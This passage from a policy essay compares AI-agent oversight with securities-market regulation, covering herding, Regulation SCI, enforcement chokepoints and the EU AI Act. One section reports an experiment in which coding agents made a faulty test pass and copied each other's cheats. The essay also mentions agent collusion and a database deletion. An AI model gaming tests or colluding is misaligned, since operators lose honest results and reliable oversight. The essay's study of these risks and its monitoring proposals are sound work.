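The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that its tests of AI risks would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). In *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) are having language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. They plan to compare these agents with traders that follow fixed rules, look for what makes agents act alike, and test ways to prevent it. The project has not yet published results.

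The Bank of England's recent warnings rest more on reasoning than on its own experiments. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thinks agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each works as intended. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has also warned of collusion among trading agents.

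The committee believes the use of agents in the most important financial functions is limited so far. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

The strongest experimental evidence on contagion between AI agents comes from programming. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to report a problem the agent couldn't solve. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

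When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

These agents broke an explicit rule, so they aren't quite comparable to the traders of 2010. But a company that tested each agent alone would have found that most of them followed the rule.

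Rejecting cheats only partly discouraged other agents from cheating, because a rejected cheat still shows them how to pass the faulty test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' unlabelled code, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings about the test.

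How far cheating spread depended heavily on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Most experiments, including the networks, used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But a study Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

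An operator should label work as accepted only after it has passed tests the agents can't see, and should send out honest agents' warnings before applying that label. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already labelled as accepted in the record. Deleting rejected cheats from the record also seems sensible, though Vaid hasn't tested it.

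### Making agents less alike

The most obvious remedy for herding is to run several models. If the 1,000 agents in the earlier example are split evenly among five models, and only agents on the same model are correlated, the variation in the total falls from 5% to about 2.3%. But if the correlation comes from a news feed that all the agents read, the variation stays at 5% however many models there are. Using several models can also keep a cheat from spreading further if agents on one of the models never copy it, as those on Claude Opus 5.5 didn't.

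Using different models also does little to prevent herding if every agent has the same reason to act. High-frequency traders in 2010 belonged to competing firms, but none of them wanted to hold many contracts. And each extra model costs the operator money to test and maintain.

Random delays spread out actions that would otherwise come all at once. If 500 agents see that a product is running out and all order it immediately, the supplier's website may fail. If each waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, the supplier gets about 50 orders a minute. A company can easily impose such a delay on its own fleet, but it is much harder to get competitors to adopt one, because whoever skips it gets the product first. The delay doesn't reduce the number of orders, so the last agents may still find nothing left.

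The 2010 sell program needed a better signal as well as more time. Its owner could have set a minimum price or made the program slow down when bids became scarce. Operators should likewise avoid tying an agent's activity to a number that the activity itself raises. For example, an agent that buys more advertising whenever visits to a website increase shouldn't count visits from other agents checking the adverts.

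Limiting what agents see of one another carries risks. Removing the shared record would have stopped Vaid's agents from copying cheats, but also from building on good work. Goldstein's algorithms needed only the market price to collude, and an exchange can hardly hide that. Adding noise to the price might stop them from punishing one another, but enough noise would make them collude through excessive caution instead.

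Central bankers and economists have suggested broader changes. Breeden raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues for separate market segments that preserve a human fallback, because people may be unable to understand or predict what AI agents will do. Separation would help only if shocks could not easily spread between the segments. In 2010, traders who bought futures and sold shares spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market within minutes.

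## Who runs the controls and who answers for failure

Separate market segments, market-wide halts and a shared audit trail all need someone who can impose them on competing firms. In American stock markets, five kinds of organisation divide that work.

### From the trading firm to the SEC

| Who | What it can see | What it can stop | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own programs and orders, on every market | Its own programs | The firm |
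| Broker | Orders that clients send through it | One order, or everything a client sends | Clients, through commissions and fees |
| Exchange | Every order on its own market | An order, a member, or all trading in a stock | Members, and buyers of its price data |
| FINRA | Linked records from all markets, and its members' books | No order directly, but it can fine, suspend or expel a broker | Brokers, and exchanges that hire it |
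| SEC | All of these records | It can fine firms, revoke registrations and reject exchanges' rules | Congress, which recovers the money through fees on trades |

The organisations that see the most trading activity are also the slowest to act. Suppose a trader bids for 9,000 shares on exchange X through broker A, with no intention of buying, and sells 500 shares on exchange Y through broker B. Broker A could have rejected the bid within microseconds, but it sees only a client place and cancel a large order. Broker B sees an ordinary sale, and each exchange sees only half of the scheme. FINRA can connect the two orders using the audit trail, but only after the trader has received his money.

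FINRA (2026) argued in a June letter to the SEC that no single market or self-regulatory organisation can supply a record covering every place where a security trades. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, such as FINRA or an exchange, that enforces rules on its own members under SEC supervision. FINRA has an interest in this argument because its subsidiary runs the audit trail, but the two-exchange example supports the argument.

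Exchanges can also assign an investigation to one body so that several exchanges don't pursue the same broker. Under a plan that took effect on 4 May 2026, FINRA handles insider trading in listed stocks by its members, no matter which participating exchange they traded on, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Sweeping Insider Trading Oversight Plan for 26 Exchanges*.

Kurshan and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for AI in finance. Regulators would add a layer above the controls at each model and each firm, running AI agents that search anonymised data from many firms for collusion or herding, and independent auditors would check the whole arrangement. The anonymised data could show a regulator that agents at six banks are all selling the same bonds. To make one of those agents stop, the regulator would also need a way to identify its bank, as investigators can identify customers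 from the IDs in the audit trail.

### Policing one's own customers

An exchange earns money when its members trade, so it has a reason to be lenient with those that trade heavily. It may also have a reason to be harsh with members that compete with it. SIFMA, a trade group for brokers, points out that exchanges used to belong to their members but are now profit-making businesses, and that they compete with brokers that run their own trading venues. Private Banker International reports that exchanges have nevertheless kept their status as self-regulatory organisations. The conflict is real, although SIFMA isn't a neutral critic, because its members pay the exchanges' fees.

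Giving the work to FINRA helps with that problem but creates another, because FINRA's members are the brokers it supervises. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, which then owned Nasdaq, had failed to oversee that market properly and had let market makers influence its regulatory work. One of the 14 undertakings in the settlement required substantial public representation in the predecessor's governance.

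FINRA's board currently has ten industry seats, one seat for the chief executive and at least eleven public seats, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest board allowed under the proposal would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive.

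FINRA argues that its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, that its professional staff control enforcement decisions, and that the SEC still oversees it. The sale removed the conflict of interest in a regulator owning a market, but it did much less to limit firms' influence over the body that investigates them, which was also part of the SEC's case in 1996. The audit committee would keep its public majority, but the committees for nominations and regulatory policy could have industry majorities.

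How a supervisor is funded matters, as does who sits on its board. FINRA (2026) accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use, so it is less tempted to fine firms to cover its costs.

Companies that supervise AI agents will have similar conflicts. A model developer that charges by the amount of text processed earns money from an agent stuck in a loop, and a marketplace may hesitate to suspend an operator that brings in a tenth of its sales. The marketplace could hire an outside body to do its surveillance and charge every operator for the service, but it would also have to let that body suspend operators without the marketplace's approval.

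### Tests and incident reports

Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, governs the computer systems that the rest of the market depends on. The SEC adopted it in November 2014 to replace a mostly voluntary inspection programme. The SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024) counted 48 organisations subject to the rule: 35 exchanges and other self-regulatory organisations, eight alternative trading systems (trading venues that aren't exchanges), and the rest organisations that processed market data or cleared trades.

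Each organisation must have written policies for keeping its systems secure and running, and must name the staff who deal with failures. It must review its systems every year and report important changes to the SEC every quarter. It must also test its backup plans with selected members and coordinate those tests with the other organisations.

If a system fails, suffers a break-in or breaks the exchange's own rules, the organisation has to start fixing the problem, notify the SEC immediately and send a written notice within 24 hours. It usually has to tell the affected members too. It then submits a final report analysing what happened. It reports trivial disruptions and break-ins quarterly, so SEC staff don't have to deal with each one separately.

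The SEC uses these reports to look for problems that recur across all 48 organisations. Nobody can do this for AI agents yet. Reid and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents record only harms that have become public, which are mostly dramatic cases such as the Replit database deletion. Companies find many subtler failures internally and have little reason to publish them. If a model update made agents at thirty companies pay some invoices twice, each company might think it had a local bug. A regulator that received thirty confidential reports within a day would probably suspect the update.

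A reporting duty needs a size threshold so that regulators don't receive notices from every business with one agent. Regulation SCI bases its threshold for alternative trading systems on their share of trading. It covers a venue that, in four of the previous six months, handled at least 1% of average daily volume in all listed stocks. It also covers a venue that handled only 0.25% of that overall volume if the venue handled at least 5% of the trading in a single stock as well. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Regulation SCI* explains that a venue is not covered if it meets one test in two months and the other test in two different months. A regulator could set similar thresholds for agent platforms, for example by their share of all payments made by agents, but someone would first have to measure the total.

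Regulation SCI doesn't cover brokers as such, although a failure at Knight Capital, a broker, moved prices in dozens of stocks. The SEC proposed covering the largest brokers in 2023, as WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes to Expand Reg SCI* (2023) describes, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Brokers still have to follow the Market Access Rule.

Joint tests are easier to require of exchanges than of the firms that trade on them. Exchanges and FINRA must take part in at least two of the four yearly tests of the market-wide halt. Most member firms are only encouraged to take part, though since 2018 the New York Stock Exchange has required selected members to join one test a year. The MWCB Working Group wanted all exchanges to do the same. It also wanted firms to attest that they had received the halt messages, or had tried to, and had sent orders after the reopening as they normally would. A test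 of an agent marketplace should include the operators, because testing only the marketplace's own systems won't show whether operators' agents obey a pause.

### Five conditions for enforcement

Market rules work partly because a broker has to register before it can do business, and its clients' orders have to pass through it and an exchange. The law defines manipulation, the broker answers for orders sent under its name, and regulators can expel it. How many of these conditions hold for AI agents depends on which of Reid and colleagues' three settings they work in:

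| Condition | One organisation in charge | Several under shared rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company lists its own agents | The platform admits operators | Nobody keeps a full list |
| Few chokepoints | The company's own gateway | The platform's gateway | Many separate services |
| Defined misconduct | Company policy | Membership terms | General law, which differs by country |
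| Liability | The company | Divided by agreement | Often an operator nobody can identify |
| Exclusion | The company switches the agent off | The platform expels the operator | Each service can ban an account |

Registering operators makes more sense than registering agents, because an agent may exist for only ten minutes. Reid and colleagues observe that liability and the threat of dismissal don't deter an agent. They argue that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for it, much as a manager answers for a team.

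Liability becomes complicated when several companies contribute to a failure. In the invoice example, the operators chose the task, the developer changed the model and a platform may have supplied the harness. In securities markets, the broker is responsible to regulators for an order sent under its name, even if a client's program produced it, and any claim against the client is a separate matter. If the same rule applied to agents, the operator would repay the supplier's customers or anyone else harmed, then try to recover the money from the developer. This is simple for the victim but hard on a small operator whose contract with the developer excludes such claims. Where operators have shared rules, their agreement can divide the cost in advance.

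Misconduct is also easiest to define within a company, which can forbid whatever it doesn't want. A marketplace can do the same in its terms. Elsewhere, laws against fraud and hacking apply, but no general law defines manipulation by AI agents the way securities law defines it for trading, so a monitoring company wouldn't know exactly what to look for.

Exclusion works only if it is expensive to come back. Suppose an operator can gain G dollars from one act of misconduct and keep the money even if the platform catches it. The platform catches it with probability q, and expulsion costs the operator V dollars. A purely self-interested operator is deterred if

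qV > G

If q, the chance that misconduct leads to expulsion, is 20% and the operator can open a new account for $10, expulsion deters only misconduct worth less than $2. A $5,000 deposit that the operator forfeits on expulsion raises the limit to just over $1,000, but large deposits would keep small, honest operators out of a marketplace. Regulators can deter brokers even though they miss a lot of misconduct, because a broker stands to lose its whole business.

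These settings can exist side by side. A shop's service agent may deal with a registered customer's agent, whose owner has accepted the shop's terms, and a minute later with an anonymous one from the open internet. The shop could let the first make returns automatically and require the second to wait for a person. An operator can also restrict its agents to marketplaces with enforceable rules. Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation chooses to enter a riskier setting. But once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation, its operator can't reverse it alone and needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute procedure or the courts.

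### Chokepoints and downloadable models

On the open internet, enforcement would have to go through companies that agents depend on. Five kinds are plausible, but openly downloadable models, which anyone can copy and run, weaken some of them much more than others:

| Chokepoint | What it can see | What it can stop | If the agent runs on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text sent to and from its models | The agent's next step | It sees and stops nothing |
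| Cloud host | Who rents which machines | All programs on a machine | It can stop rented machines but not the operator's own |
| Agent platform | Tool calls made through its harness | One call, agent or customer | It keeps its control unless the operator uses another harness |
| Payment network | Amount, payer and recipient | A payment or an account | Little changes |
| Tool provider, such as an email service | Requests to its own service | A request or an account | Little changes |

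Once a developer has published a model for download, it can't withdraw the copies or make anyone install a correction, so any duty that depends on the developer has to apply before publication. This limits developers' usefulness as a point of control, even though there are few leading ones and they can act within seconds. Cloud hosts keep some control over the larger downloadable models, which need specialised chips that many operators rent, but models the size of the two that Barclays tested can run on a single well-equipped computer.

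Downloadable models also have advantages for supervision. An operator can monitor their internal activity, as Barclays did. It can also keep an exact copy of the version it used, which an investigator could test years later. The provider of a closed model may have retired it by then.

Payment networks are the closest equivalent to an exchange. There are few large ones, banks already have to check who their customers are, and a computer can check the amount of each payment against a limit. The networks often bear part of the cost of fraud, so their interests conflict less with supervision than a model developer's do. But they can't stop an agent that publishes a password or deletes a database, and some agents may avoid them by paying in cryptocurrency.

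Tool providers can stop such actions because an email service sees the email and a database company sees the deletion. But there are far too many of them for one regulator to supervise the way the SEC supervises exchanges. A practical arrangement would probably put the strictest duties on payment networks and the largest email, cloud and software services, and rely on model developers to stop agents quickly when the fault lies in a closed model. An agent that used a downloaded model on its operator's own computer to break into small websites would still escape most of these controls.

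### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, but the ones most relevant to monitoring agents don't apply yet. Developers of high-risk AI systems will have to build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the systems, and they will have to report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems will have to monitor them, keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee them.

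These duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

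The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. An agent that ranks job applicants will count as high-risk, but one that orders office equipment generally won't, however many copies its operator runs. Separately, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. These duties cover the model rather than each operator's fleet.

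The Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that such rules assume an infrastructure for monitoring agents at scale that doesn't yet exist in mature form. The postponement gives companies time to build it but also removes a reason to hurry.

The United States relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

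The auditors will therefore start before they have a common standard to audit against. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will also have a reason not to upset its client. The accord creates no licence that a company could lose for breaking its promise. Its six signatories include leading model developers and the main maker of AI chips, but no payment network, and its commitments don't bind the thousands of businesses that operate agents.

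Voluntary supervision can still be a first step. The SEC began its inspection programme for exchanges' computers in 1989 and later used that experience to write Regulation SCI. But the change to binding duties took 25 years and followed a series of failures at exchanges and other trading venues.

### Before or after the disaster

Some people fear that early rules will lock in the wrong design. Rule 611 may be an example from stock markets. It generally stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange is showing. If the lowest offer on one exchange is $20.02, another can't normally sell the same shares to an investor at $20.03. Critics say this forces firms to connect to every exchange with a good price and pay its fees, even if the exchange is small.

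The current version dates from 2005, and the SEC proposed to repeal it in June 2026. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the rule had "hindered — rather than enhanced" the markets' long-term growth, according to Mondo Visione's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Regulation NMS Rules 611 And 610(e)* (2026). However, he had opposed the rule from the start, and Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026) credits it with helping individual investors get fair treatment. The example suggests that a disputed rule can last for two decades once firms have built their systems around it, but it doesn't prove that the design was wrong.

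Waiting also has risks. The market-wide halt followed the crash of 1987, and the price bands and the Consolidated Audit Trail followed the Flash Crash of 2010. Rules written after a disaster can also be hasty. Exchanges introduced their first single-stock circuit breakers a month after the Flash Crash and began replacing them less than three years later, and China's market-wide breaker lasted four trading days.

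Srikumar and Nguyen draw on cybersecurity to argue that monitoring costs more when companies build it after a breach. The case for waiting is also weaker for AI agents than it was for stocks, because exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash, while a leak of millions of medical records can't be undone.

Duties to register, keep records or report incidents are less risky to impose early than numerical limits, because they depend less on guesses about how agents will fail. A limit on tool calls per minute, for example, could be out of date within a year. Legislators could therefore settle early who has to report and to whom, and let a regulator adjust the numerical limits. They could also give those limits an expiry date. The present triggers for the market-wide halt began as a pilot in 2012, so nine years later the MWCB Working Group had to justify keeping them, using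 data from four real halts.
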